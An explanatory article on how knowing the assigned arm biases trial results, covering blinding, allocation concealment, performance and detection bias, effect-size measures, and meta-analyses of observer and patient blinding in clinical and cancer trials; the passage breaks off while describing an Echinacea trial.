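# How knowing the assigned arm inflates apparent effects in evaluations of interventions

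## What does it mean to know the assigned arm, and how can that change a result?

A controlled trial estimates what an intervention does by comparing people who receive it with similar people who do not. If participants, or the people who deliver the treatment or measure the outcome, know who received it, that knowledge can shift the result, often in the intervention's favour, without changing the intervention's real effect. Researchers have studied this bias mostly in medicine, where the usual defence is to keep people unaware of who received what, which is called blinding or masking. It can arise wherever people judge an outcome, including in evaluations of AI systems.

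In a hypothetical trial of a new tablet for chronic back pain, a computer randomly assigns two hundred people to two arms, the groups that the trial compares, with a hundred people in each. People in the treated arm take the new tablet every day for eight weeks. Those in the control arm take a placebo, a tablet that looks and tastes the same but has no active ingredient. At the end, everyone rates their pain from 0 to 100, and the researchers subtract the control arm's mean from the treated arm's mean. A difference of −10 means that the treated arm reported ten points less pain, on average, than the control arm.

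Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start. People with severe pain, or with a long history of it, land in both arms in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with traits that nobody thought to record. But random assignment doesn't keep the arms alike once the trial begins. Suppose the researchers had given the control arm no tablet. From the first day, only one arm would take the active ingredient, and everyone would know which one. Both differences come from the same random draw, so randomisation cannot separate their effects. A larger trial would not help either, because 20,000 participants would only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the ingredient and the knowledge.

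People often confuse blinding with allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment until a participant has enrolled. Suppose a doctor holds the next envelope up to the light and sees that it contains a placebo assignment. She might send a patient in severe pain home and enrol him a day later, when the next assignment is the new tablet. The arms would then differ before treatment began. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, concealment protects the sequence of assignments until allocation, and blinding protects it afterwards. Researchers can always conceal the allocation, but blinding is sometimes impossible, because a participant can tell, for example, whether a blood sample came from the ear or the thumb. A trial with good concealment may therefore still be open-label, meaning that participants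 and those treating them know the arm.

The two safeguards affect each other. Many trials assign participants in blocks, so that every four consecutive people include, say, two treated and two controls. In an open-label trial, a doctor who has seen two treated patients and one control in a block knows that the next patient will be a control. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 179 open trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the assignment. So if open-label trials report larger effects than blinded ones, some of the gap may come from who got into each arm rather than from what people did once they knew the assignment.

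Blind testing began as a way of checking healers whom established authorities distrusted. Kaptchuk (2011), in *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases*, traces it to exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century. In an early medical example, a commission appointed by Louis XVI of France in 1784 investigated animal magnetism, the force with which Anton Mesmer claimed to cure disease. The commissioners, including Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, blindfolded people and told them, sometimes falsely, whether they were receiving the magnetism. People felt its effects only when told it was at work, whatever the magnetiser was doing. The commissioners attributed the effects to imagination but, as Donaldson (2014) points out in *The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*, did not deny that patients felt better. Donaldson also describes an unblinded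 trial that Mesmer had proposed in 1780, in which twenty-four patients would draw lots for his treatment or ordinary medicine. The commission's tests were blinded but not randomised, and medicine was slow to combine the two methods. Between 1911 and 1914 Adolf Bingel, in Germany, gave 937 patients alternately diphtheria antitoxin or plain horse serum, and only he knew who had received which. According to Kaptchuk, though, such methods stayed at the margins of medical research until random assignment gained acceptance in the second half of the twentieth century. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, write that blinding has been an established principle since around 1950.

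### Who can know the arm

Five groups of people can influence a trial's result if they know the assigned arm: the participants, the care providers (doctors, nurses, physiotherapists), the data collectors who take the measurements, the outcome assessors who decide whether an outcome has occurred, and the analysts who turn the data into an estimate. One person often fills more than one of these roles. For example, a surgeon may operate on a patient and later examine the wound. In the back-pain trial, the participants are also the assessors because they rate their own pain, so adding an independent, blinded examiner would not stop knowledge of the arm from affecting the pain score.

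Researchers often call trials "double-blind", but the term has no settled meaning. Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Blinding in randomised trials*, write that, despite the name, it usually means that three groups are unaware of the assignments (participants, investigators and assessors). But *In the dark* (2002) counted eight combinations of blinded groups among 83 trials that called themselves double-blind. A later survey, cited in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asked researchers from 200 such trials whom they had blinded and found 18 combinations. About one trial in five had left participants, healthcare providers or data collectors unblinded.

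This matters because knowing the assigned arm can bias the results differently depending on who knows it. If the radiologist is blinded but the patient isn't, that knowledge can bias the pain score but not the X-ray reading. A reader can't tell from the label "double-blind" which of the two to trust. CONSORT advises naming the blinded groups instead of using the term by itself.

### How the knowledge changes the result

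A woman who knows that she is taking the new tablet may expect it to work. That expectation can ease her pain, and it can also lead her to rate the same pain lower. Nobody can check whether a pain is really a 60 or a 55, so a small shift in her rating would go undetected. Schulz and Grimes note that people who get the new treatment may feel hopeful or apprehensive, and that people who get the standard one may feel deprived or relieved. They think hope is probably the more common reaction to a new treatment, because people assume that new means improved, even though the evidence they cite suggests that new treatments are as likely to be worse than standard ones as better. If a disappointed control patient rates her pain five points too high, the gap between the arms widens as much as if a hopeful treated patient rates hers five points too low.

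Knowing the assigned arm also affects what participants do. A man who knows he isn't getting the active tablet may seek other treatment (co-treatment), such as ibuprofen or a massage. He may also stop following the trial's instructions or drop out. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, found more drop-out, and signs of more co-treatment, among controls who knew their arm than among blinded controls.

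Drop-out can distort a result even if everyone who stays reports their pain accurately. Suppose the treated arm ends the back-pain trial with a mean of 50 and the control arm would have ended it with a mean of 55. Twenty controls, with a mean score of 75, lose patience and leave to seek treatment elsewhere. The remaining eighty have a mean of 50, so the tablet's five-point advantage no longer appears in the data. If the twenty controls in the least pain had left instead, the tablet would have looked better than it is.

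**Care providers.** A doctor who believes in the new tablet can pass her confidence on to the patients who take it. She may also treat the two arms differently. Schulz and Grimes list extra treatments, changes of dose, decisions to withdraw a patient from the trial, and encouragement to continue or stop. Each of these can be good medicine for the patient. For example, a doctor who sees a control patient in pain, and knows he is on a placebo, may reasonably send him to a physiotherapist, but for that patient the trial is then comparing the tablet with a placebo plus physiotherapy.

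**Measurement and judgment.** Data collectors decide when to measure, how often, and whether to repeat a reading that looks wrong. A nurse might take a second blood-pressure reading whenever a treated patient's first one is surprisingly high, but accept high readings from controls. Some high readings are flukes, so the second reading will tend to be lower. This lowers the treated arm's average even though nobody has written down a false number. In a walking test, a collector can produce a similar difference by encouraging one arm more than the other.

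Assessors have the most discretion in doubtful cases. Suppose a physiotherapist classifies each of the 200 participants as improved or not, and the tablet does nothing. In each arm, 20 people have clearly improved, 50 clearly have not, and 30 could go either way. A blinded physiotherapist would call about half of the doubtful cases improved in both arms, which gives 35 against 35. A physiotherapist who knows the arms and expects the tablet to work might call 18 of the doubtful cases improved among the treated and 12 among the controls. That gives 38 against 32, a difference of six percentage points even though the tablet does nothing, and none of her decisions would look unreasonable to a colleague. Similarly, in a placebo-controlled trial in multiple sclerosis that Schulz and Grimes cite, the ratings of neurologists who knew the treatment showed an apparent benefit, but those of blinded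 neurologists did not.

**Analysis.** After the data are collected, an analyst must decide which time point and outcome to emphasise, and whether to exclude patients who, for instance, took only half of their tablets. More than one choice may be defensible. If a treatment has no effect on any of five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will still reach statistical significance (P < 0.05) is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An analyst who knows which arm received the treatment may choose the options that favour it. If the arms are labelled only A and B, she can still search for a striking difference, but she can't tell whether it favours the treatment she hopes will succeed.

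Knowing the assigned arm can change a result without anyone cheating. *Blinding in clinical trials and other studies* (2000), a statistics note in the *BMJ*, answers the complaint that a demand for blinding insults the integrity of researchers and patients by saying that the bias is often subconscious. A promise to be objective is therefore a weak substitute for blinding. The physiotherapist in the example could make that promise sincerely and still arrive at 38 against 32.

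### Three parts of an observed difference

All of these routes fit into one sum:

observed difference = effect of the treatment + effect of changed behaviour and care + effect of changed measurement

To see where the sum comes from, write down what makes up the mean score in each arm. Let *b* be the mean pain that participants would have had without the tablet and without anyone knowing the arms. Let *t* be the tablet's own effect. Let *c* be whatever expectations, behaviour and care add to or take away from participants' actual pain, and let *m* be the gap between their actual pain and the pain that ends up in the results. Then:

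- mean in the treated arm = *b* + *t* + *c*₁ + *m*₁
- mean in the control arm = *b* + *c*₀ + *m*₀
- difference = *t* + (*c*₁ − *c*₀) + (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Randomisation gives both arms the same *b*, apart from chance, so *b* cancels out. The term (*c*₁ − *c*₀) is performance bias, which arises when knowing the arm changes behaviour or care during the trial. The term (*m*₁ − *m*₀) is detection bias, which arises when knowing the arm changes how people report, measure or judge an outcome. Some writers call it ascertainment bias, and it is also called observer bias when it comes from the assessor. Drop-out and selective analysis belong with *m* here because they change whose pain is counted, although many methodologists put drop-out in its own category.

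Suppose that the tablet really lowers pain by 5 points, that extra attention to the treated patients lowers it by another 2, and that hopeful reporting takes off 3 more. An open-label trial will find a difference of −10, twice the true effect. A trial with effective blinding will find about −5. Its participants may be just as hopeful and their reports just as inaccurate, but this now affects both arms equally, so it cancels out. A placebo works in the same way, by ensuring that people in both arms respond to the act of taking a tablet.

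Blinding only the assessors shrinks (*m*₁ − *m*₀) in the sum but leaves (*c*₁ − *c*₀) unchanged. Moustgaard and colleagues used this to separate the two biases. When blinded observers recorded the outcome, the team attributed any remaining influence of unblinded patients to performance bias. When patients reported their own outcomes, the team treated the influence as a mixture of both biases, because a lower pain score may mean that patients felt less pain or that they described the same pain more favourably.

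The sum is a simplification, because physiotherapy might make the tablet work better or leave less for it to improve, and then the parts would not simply add up. There is also a dispute about whether the middle term is always a bias. Pragmatic trials measure how a treatment performs in everyday life, where patients and their doctors know what the patients are taking, so blinding them would make the trial less like the situation it is supposed to represent. A health service that wants to know what will happen if it offers the tablet may reasonably want the extra 2 points included. It has no such reason to include the 3 points that come from hopeful reporting, unless it also counts the patients' more cheerful descriptions as a benefit.

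### Why pain is more exposed than death

An assessor has almost no freedom in deciding whether a patient has died, so the measurement term is close to zero for death from any cause. Schulz and Grimes, like *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, regard blinding the assessor as unlikely to matter for this outcome. Pain is a subjective outcome, meaning that it depends on someone's report or judgment, and knowing the assigned arm can affect it by every route at once.

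Knowing the assigned arm can even affect how many patients die. If doctors monitor the treated patients more closely and catch complications earlier, fewer of those patients may die, and an accurate count of deaths will still be misleading about the drug. Cause of death is more open to bias than death itself, because somebody has to decide whether it was the heart or the lungs.

Most outcomes lie between these extremes. Moustgaard and colleagues scored observer-reported outcomes from 1 to 3 by how much they depend on the observer's judgment. Heart rate got a 1, a superficial infection of a surgical wound got a 2, and a depression scale filled in by a clinician got a 3. They put decisions such as readmission to hospital in a separate group. Readmission is a matter of record, but the doctor who decided on it may have known the patient's arm. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) instead counted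 hospitalisation as objective in *The impact of blinding on trial results*. The first classification seems safer for an open-label trial, since recording a decision accurately doesn't remove bias from the decision.

### When the bias runs the other way

Knowing the assigned arm can also make a treatment look worse than it is. A sceptical assessor may judge doubtful cases against the new tablet. Controls who buy ibuprofen lower their own pain and narrow the difference between the arms. If the tablet's real effect is −5 and the controls' extra medicine gives them 3 points of relief, the measured effect will be −2. A doctor who feels sorry for the controls and gives them more time also shrinks the measured effect. People who know they are taking a new drug may watch themselves for harm and report more headaches than people who know they are taking nothing, which makes the drug look less safe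 than it is.

The direction of the bias thus depends on who knows the arm, what they expect or want, and what they can do about it. There is good reason to suspect exaggeration when the investigators are enthusiastic about a new treatment and the outcome is a pain score. If a trial compares two established drugs and nobody much prefers either, there is little reason to suspect bias in either direction. An average over many trials can therefore mislead. If knowledge of the arm adds 3 points to the apparent benefit in half of the trials and removes 3 points in the other half, the average bias is zero even though every trial's result is wrong. Moustgaard and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how much the bias varies as well as its average.

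### How researchers express the size of the bias

Trials measure different outcomes on different scales, so comparing them requires a common unit. The table continues the back-pain example with two versions of the trial, one blinded and one open-label. The standard deviation of the pain scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, is 20 points in both. "Severe pain" means a score above 55. All the numbers are invented.

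| | Blinded trial | Open-label trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pain, treated and control | 50 and 55 | 45 and 55 |
| Standardised mean difference | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Severe pain, treated and control | 39 and 50 of 100 | 29 and 50 of 100 |
| Odds ratio | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) is the difference between the two arms' means divided by the standard deviation. In the blinded trial it is (50 − 55) / 20 = −0.25, and in the open-label trial it is (45 − 55) / 20 = −0.50. Less pain is better, so a negative SMD means a benefit.

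The *dSMD* is the SMD from the unblinded data minus the SMD from the blinded data. Here it is −0.50 − (−0.25) = −0.25, so the open-label trial exaggerates the benefit by a quarter of a standard deviation, or 5 points on the pain scale. When negative numbers stand for benefit, a dSMD below zero means that the unblinded data look more favourable.

The *odds ratio* (OR) is used for outcomes that either happen or do not. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. In the blinded trial, the odds of severe pain are 39/61 = 0.64 in the treated arm and 50/50 = 1 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is 0.64. In the open-label trial, it is (29/71) / (50/50) = 0.41. Because severe pain is a bad outcome, a ratio below 1 indicates a benefit.

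The *ratio of odds ratios* (ROR) is the odds ratio from the unblinded data divided by the odds ratio from the blinded data, in this case 0.41 / 0.64 = 0.64. A value below 1 means that the unblinded data look more favourable. If the ROR were 0.90, a treatment with an odds ratio of 0.80 in blinded trials would have one of 0.72 in unblinded trials, and a treatment with no effect, whose true odds ratio is 1, would have one of 0.90. The direction of the ROR depends on which outcome is counted. If the researchers had counted people *free* of severe pain, both odds ratios and the ROR would have been above 1 for the same patients. Moustgaard and colleagues and Pitre and colleagues both coded their data so that an ROR below 1 means the unblinded trials exaggerated the effect.

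A simple formula connects the two kinds of measure:

ln(OR) = SMD × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × SMD

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rests on the assumption that the scores in each arm follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, with the same spread in both arms. Call the curve's scale *s*. Its standard deviation is then *s* × π/√3. For an arm with mean μ, the logarithm of the odds of scoring above some cut-off *k* is (μ − *k*)/*s*. Subtract the control arm's value from the treated arm's, and the cut-off disappears. What remains is the difference between the means divided by *s*, which equals the SMD times π/√3.

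In the example, multiplying the SMD of −0.25 by 1.81 gives ln(OR) = −0.45, or an odds ratio of 0.64, which matches the table. The same factor converts a dSMD to an ROR through ln(ROR) = 1.81 × dSMD, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Hróbjartsson and colleagues relied on the logistic assumption to convert odds ratios to SMDs, and Moustgaard and colleagues converted SMDs to odds ratios so they could analyse pain scores and event counts together.

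The conversion also helps compare thresholds for how much bias is too much. Pitre and colleagues treated an ROR of 0.90 and a dSMD of 0.1 in size as the smallest differences that matter. By the formula, a dSMD of −0.1 corresponds to an ROR of about 0.83, and an ROR of 0.90 to a dSMD of about −0.06. They therefore tolerated considerably more bias in continuous outcomes, such as pain scores, than in events.

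## How much do outcome assessors who know the arm inflate effects?

The most direct way to measure observer bias is to have two people score every patient's outcome, one who knows the arm and one who doesn't, and then calculate the treatment's effect from each set of scores. Both calculations cover the same patients, with the same treatment and care, so *t* and (*c*₁ − *c*₀) in the sum from the previous section are identical. Subtracting the blinded result from the unblinded one leaves only what the unblinded assessor's knowledge added to the measurement. Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones is less reliable, because researchers who blind their assessors may also run larger and more careful trials.

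Few trials score outcomes twice. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson's group at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen searched for those that do and published three reviews, one for each common type of outcome. The search for the first two reviews found about 4,000 records, but only a few dozen were suitable trials. The group excluded trials in which one assessor could see the other's scores, because the two judgments would not have been independent.

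### The three reviews

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 trials in which assessors who knew the arm and assessors who didn't had both judged a binary outcome, such as whether a leg ulcer had healed by week 12. Most of these outcomes were subjective. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) covered ratings, such as the severity of wrinkles or of Parkinson's disease. It included 24 trials, of which 16 could be pooled. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) covered how long something took to happen, such as a fracture healing. It included 18 trials, of which 11 could be pooled.

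| Type of outcome | Trials pooled (patients) | Measure of bias | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 21 (4,391) | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 45% |
| Measurement scale | 16 (2,854) | dSMD | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) | 46% |
| Time to event | 11 (1,969) | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12) | 44% |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in the two arms. As with the ratio of odds ratios (ROR), a ratio of hazard ratios below 1 means that the unblinded scores look more favourable. I² is the share of the variation between trials that chance alone would not explain.

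The 2012 review describes its ROR of 0.64 as an exaggeration of 36%, which applies to odds ratios. For risk ratios, which compare the proportions of patients who have the event, the exaggeration was 22%.

The result for measurement scales, a dSMD of −0.23, is almost the same size, since it corresponds to an ROR of 0.66 by the formula in the previous section. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because seven of the 16 trials were also among the 21 in the binary review. Blinded assessors in the 16 trials found an average SMD of −0.34, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by about 68%, with a wide interval of 14% to 230%.

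The ROR ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 binary trials, and the unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 15 of them. The pooled estimate depends partly on two unusual trials in which each patient received both treatments, one on each side of the body. Without those two, the ROR was 0.74 (interval 0.54 to 1.02). In 12 trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues could account for both assessors having scored the same patients, and the estimate was 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94). An exaggeration of about a quarter may therefore be a safer estimate for the binary trials than 36%.

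### What else differed between the assessors

Ideally, the two assessors would differ only in whether they knew the arm. But a surgeon might inspect a scar on the patient while a blinded colleague looked at a photograph of it. For their first two reviews, Hróbjartsson's group checked every trial for five such problems: a delay between the two assessments, different kinds of assessor, different procedures, blinding that might have failed, and patients whom only one assessor had seen. None of the 21 trials with binary outcomes was free of all five problems, and only one of the 16 with measurement-scale outcomes was. That trial's dSMD of −0.22 was close to the average, but its interval ran from −0.61 to 0.16.

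The difference in procedure could produce a gap even if the assessors were unbiased. A photograph may not show a real improvement that is obvious in the examination room. The blinded score would then understate the treatment's effect, and the unblinded score would look exaggerated by comparison. The 2013 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues shows some sign of this. The dSMD was −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06) in the six trials where both assessors used the same procedure, and −0.30 (−0.57 to −0.02) in the ten where they used different ones. The contrast is much smaller in the binary trials, with RORs of 0.72 and 0.61. The intervals are too wide for a firm conclusion, but part of the apparent observer bias may come from the photographs.

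### How assessors can agree on most patients and still disagree about the treatment

Two assessors can agree on nearly every patient and still reach quite different verdicts on the treatment. In an invented example, a trial compares a new wound dressing with the usual one, and the new dressing is no better. Each arm has 200 patients, of whom 30 have clearly unhealed wounds, 130 have clearly healed wounds, and 40 have borderline wounds. A blinded assessor calls 20 of the borderline wounds unhealed in each arm. An assessor who knows the arm calls 10 of them unhealed in the new-dressing arm and 30 in the control arm.

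| | Blinded assessor | Assessor who knows the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Unhealed, treated arm | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unhealed, control arm | 50 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Odds ratio | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The second assessor's ratings make a useless dressing appear to cut the odds of an unhealed wound by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.92), a result that would count as statistically significant. Yet the two assessors could produce these totals while disagreeing about only 10 patients in each arm, or 20 out of 400. They would then agree on 95% of patients, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, would be 0.87, a value most researchers would regard as excellent.

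Now suppose a third assessor disagrees with the blinded one about 20 patients in each arm, calling 10 wounds healed that he called unhealed and 10 unhealed that he called healed. Agreement falls to 90%, but she still counts 50 unhealed wounds in each arm, so the odds ratio is still 1. The level of agreement doesn't measure bias, because it depends only on the number of disagreements and not on whether they favour one arm.

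Hróbjartsson and colleagues found this pattern in 12 real trials with binary outcomes and suitable data, where the assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. They also calculated how many unblinded judgments would have to change in each trial to bring the ROR to 1. The median was 2.5 patients, or 3% of those assessed. Most of the disagreements thus had little effect on the comparison between the arms, and a small surplus in one direction was enough to produce the bias. A treatment effect depends on the difference between two counts of events. Those counts are usually much smaller than the number of patients, so a few doubtful cases can alter the result considerably.

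Across the binary trials, the unblinded assessors were lenient towards both arms, whereas the invented assessor was lenient towards treated patients and severe towards controls. The unblinded assessors recorded 984 treatment failures and the blinded assessors 1,335. The unblinded count was 35% lower in the treated arms and 18% lower in the control arms. Only the extra leniency towards treated patients distorts the comparison between arms, because the rest affects both.

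Training assessors until they agree is therefore a poor substitute for blinding them. The largest bias in the measurement-scale review came from a trial comparing Artecoll, an injectable wrinkle filler, with collagen. The trial used a reliable rating scale, for which an earlier study had reported an intraclass correlation (another index of agreement) of 0.87. Three investigators who rated photographs without knowing the treatment still found an SMD of only −0.47, compared with −1.57 for the investigators who had given the injections.

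### The multiple sclerosis trial

The best-known case is the multiple sclerosis trial that Schulz and Grimes cite. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994, reprinted 2001) describes this Canadian trial, which used two neurologists for every examination, one blinded and one not. One of the three groups received intravenous cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with prednisone. Another took both drugs by mouth and had weekly plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third had a sham plasma exchange and placebo medicines.

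Neither treatment did better than placebo on the blinded neurologists' scores. On the unblinded neurologists' scores, plasma exchange appeared to have a statistically significant benefit at 6, 12 and 24 months, but intravenous cyclophosphamide did not. Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding had prevented a false positive.

The case is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. In their 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues note that the false benefit appeared for only one of the two treatments and was inconsistent across time points. When they combined the two treated groups and looked at the patients who had got worse by 12 months, the ROR was 0.81, in the expected direction, but the interval ran from 0.40 to 1.61. Reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed the difference. The trial shows that unblinded assessors can find a benefit that blinded ones do not,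 but it is a poor guide to how large the bias usually is.

### Assessors who favour the control

The time-to-event review found bias in both directions. Four of its 11 trials compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form for cytomegalovirus retinitis, a sight-threatening eye infection in people with AIDS. In these trials, unblinded assessors tended to favour the control, with a ratio of hazard ratios of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). The other seven trials compared a new treatment with placebo, no treatment or an established alternative. Their ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%. Hróbjartsson and colleagues considered the overall ratio of 0.88 misleading because it averages two opposite biases.

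The results that the Syntex Cooperative Oral Ganciclovir Study Group (1995) reported in *Oral ganciclovir as maintenance treatment for cytomegalovirus retinitis* show how large the reversed bias can be. The study group randomly assigned 123 people to oral or intravenous ganciclovir. Eye doctors who knew the assignments examined the patients, and a grader who did not know the assignments read photographs of the retina.

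| Mean time until the retinitis progressed | Intravenous | Oral | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded grader | 62 days | 57 days | 0.63 |
| Eye doctors who knew the arm | 96 days | 68 days | 0.03 |

The doctors judged the oral drug clearly inferior to the infusion, while the grader found little difference between them. The doctors may have doubted that a capsule could match an infusion and looked harder for deterioration in the patients who took it. They also detected progression later than the grader did in both arms, which again suggests that they were lenient overall but more so towards one arm, this time the infusion they already trusted.

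Some assessors who know the arm may favour the control over the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest in their 2013 review that a conscientious assessor who expects to be biased toward the new treatment may overcompensate.

### Local investigators and central reviewers in cancer trials

Cancer trials provide many more outcomes judged by two parties, and the differences between the two judgements are small on average. Many of these trials measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. Another common measure is the objective response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink by a specified amount or disappear. Investigators at each hospital assess the scans, and some trials also send them to a central panel that does not know the arm. In an open-label trial, a hospital investigator who believes in the new drug may delay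 declaring that a patient's cancer has progressed.

Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, compared local investigators' judgments with those from central review. Across 92 trial reports on progression-free survival, the ratio of hazard ratios was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98), so local investigators exaggerated the benefit by about 5%. Across 74 reports on response rates, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09), which indicates no average difference. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* (2026) also describes general agreement between the two in melanoma trials.

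Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, found a similar result in trials supported by the drug company Roche. They divided the central hazard ratio by the local one, so a result *above* 1 means that local investigators exaggerated the benefit. The result was 1.062 (1.016 to 1.110) in open-label comparisons, equivalent to 0.94 on Funada's scale, and 1.014 (0.958 to 1.073) in double-blind comparisons. The double-blind result is a useful benchmark because neither local investigators nor central reviewers should know the arm in those trials, so any gap between them must have other causes, such as differences in training. Dividing 1.062 by 1.014 suggests that knowing the arm exaggerates the benefit by about 5%, although the two intervals overlap.

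Although the average difference was small, some individual trials showed large ones. The central panel's hazard ratio was more than 15% higher than the local one, meaning a weaker benefit, in 14 of the 38 open-label comparisons and three of the 17 double-blind ones. Large gaps were more common in small trials, and some would have arisen by chance. Of the 46 comparisons that the trials had planned to test formally, 40 led to the same conclusion on both sets of judgments. Five reached significance only on the local judgments, and one only on the central ones. Lian and colleagues worked for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, and they argue for less use of central review, which is expensive. But they had access to every eligible trial the company had supported, so selective publication cannot explain their results.

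Selective reporting may explain some of Funada and colleagues' result. Only about 62% of the reports that described both kinds of assessment of progression-free survival gave both results, and a sponsor has little reason to publish a discrepancy. Funada and colleagues wrote to researchers 121 times for missing details and received 15 replies, one of which had enough information to use. In 42 of their 114 reports, it was unclear whether the central reviewers were blinded.

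Agreement between central and local reviewers can also understate the bias, because a biased local decision can affect the central result. Suppose a local investigator decides that a control patient's cancer has progressed and moves him to another drug, but the central panel looks at the scans and disagrees. The trial may have no further scans to show when his cancer really did progress, so the statisticians count him as progression-free up to that point and then drop him from the analysis. This is called informative censoring, because the reason he left the analysis is related to his prognosis.

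Still, there are good reasons to expect less bias here than in the judgment of a scar. Trials usually define progression and response by written rules for measuring tumours on scans. Progression-free survival also includes deaths, which require almost no judgment from assessors. If the small averages are accurate, they are consistent with the findings on subjective outcomes in Hróbjartsson's reviews.

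The control arm also helps, because it cancels any leniency that both arms share. A review of cancer trials without a control arm found that local investigators reported significantly higher response rates than blinded central reviewers did (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022, *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*).

### How often cancer trials blind anyone

Brown, Msaouel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, examined 237 phase III trials (the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval) whose main outcome was progression. Patients and doctors were both blinded in 105 trials (44%), and blinded central reviewers supplied the main result in 111 (47%). Only 39 trials (16%) had both safeguards, and by subtraction 60, about a quarter, had neither. The published reports of 50 trials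 did not make clear who had assessed progression or whether they knew the arm.

Another 45 trials used blinded central review to check the main result. Central review and local assessment led to the same overall conclusion in all but one of the trials that clearly reported both. However, the paper's totals imply that 33 of the 45 trials were double-blind. Local investigators in those trials weren't supposed to know the arm either, so their agreement with the central panel is weak evidence about how investigators assess outcomes when they do know it.

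Brown and colleagues also found that trials whose main result came from blinded central review were more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 1.84 (1.06 to 3.18). If unblinded assessment were the main reason for positive results, these trials should have been less likely to succeed. But the trials differed in many other ways, including their sponsors and probably their general quality, and the analysis did not adjust for these differences. It also cannot show how central review affected any one trial's result.

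### Why trials with both kinds of assessor may be untypical

The estimates from Hróbjartsson's reviews apply to other trials only if unblinded assessors behave the same way when they work alone, and they may not. An assessor who knows that a blinded colleague will score the same patient may take more care than one working alone, which would make the reviews underestimate the usual bias. He may also take less care, because the trial's main result doesn't depend on his scores, and the reviews would then overestimate the bias. In ten of the 21 binary trials, the researchers collected unblinded scores as a backup for missing blinded ones, or to see how well the two matched. Researchers may also be more willing to pay for a second assessor when they already suspect that the outcome is open to bias, which would again make the reviews overestimate the usual bias.

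Selective publication doesn't seem to have distorted the estimate much. Researchers might publish a comparison of assessors because it revealed a striking bias, as in the multiple sclerosis trial, but the four binary trials whose publications focused on observer bias had an ROR of 0.84, closer to 1 than the 0.59 in the other 17.

The trials also covered a limited part of medicine. Fifteen of the 21 trials with binary outcomes tested surgery or another procedure, and none had a clearly objective outcome. The ROR was 0.93 for moderately subjective outcomes and 0.55 for clearly subjective ones. The trials with measurement-scale outcomes showed the same trend, with dSMDs of −0.04 and −0.29 respectively. Neither trend was statistically significant, and only a handful of trials had moderately subjective outcomes, so the reviews support but don't establish the expected link between subjectivity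 and bias.

Hróbjartsson and his colleagues advise against using their averages to correct the result of an unblinded trial. The averages include trials whose assessors probably had no preference, so an assessor with a strong preference is likely to introduce more bias than the average. The same amount of bias also matters more when the true effect is small. A shift of 0.23 standard deviations would exaggerate a true SMD of −0.8 by 29% but would more than double one of −0.2.

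## How much do participants who know the arm inflate effects?

Only the patient feels her pain, so a blinded assessor cannot score it independently. To measure how much patients' knowledge of their arm changes a result, researchers have to randomise that knowledge along with the treatment. They assign some patients to a blinded comparison of treatment and control, and others to an open comparison that is otherwise the same. The difference between the two results is the effect of knowing the arm. In their 2014 review of patient blinding, Hróbjartsson and colleagues found 12 trials, with 3,869 patients in total, that allowed this calculation.

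### Randomising what patients know

Two of the 12 trials had four arms. One tested Echinacea, a herbal remedy, on 719 people with colds. One group knew they were taking Echinacea capsules, and another knew they were getting no capsules. The other two groups took either Echinacea or an identical placebo capsule and didn't know which. The other four-arm trial, in 409 people with chronic fatigue syndrome, tested distant healing, in which healers try to help patients from afar.

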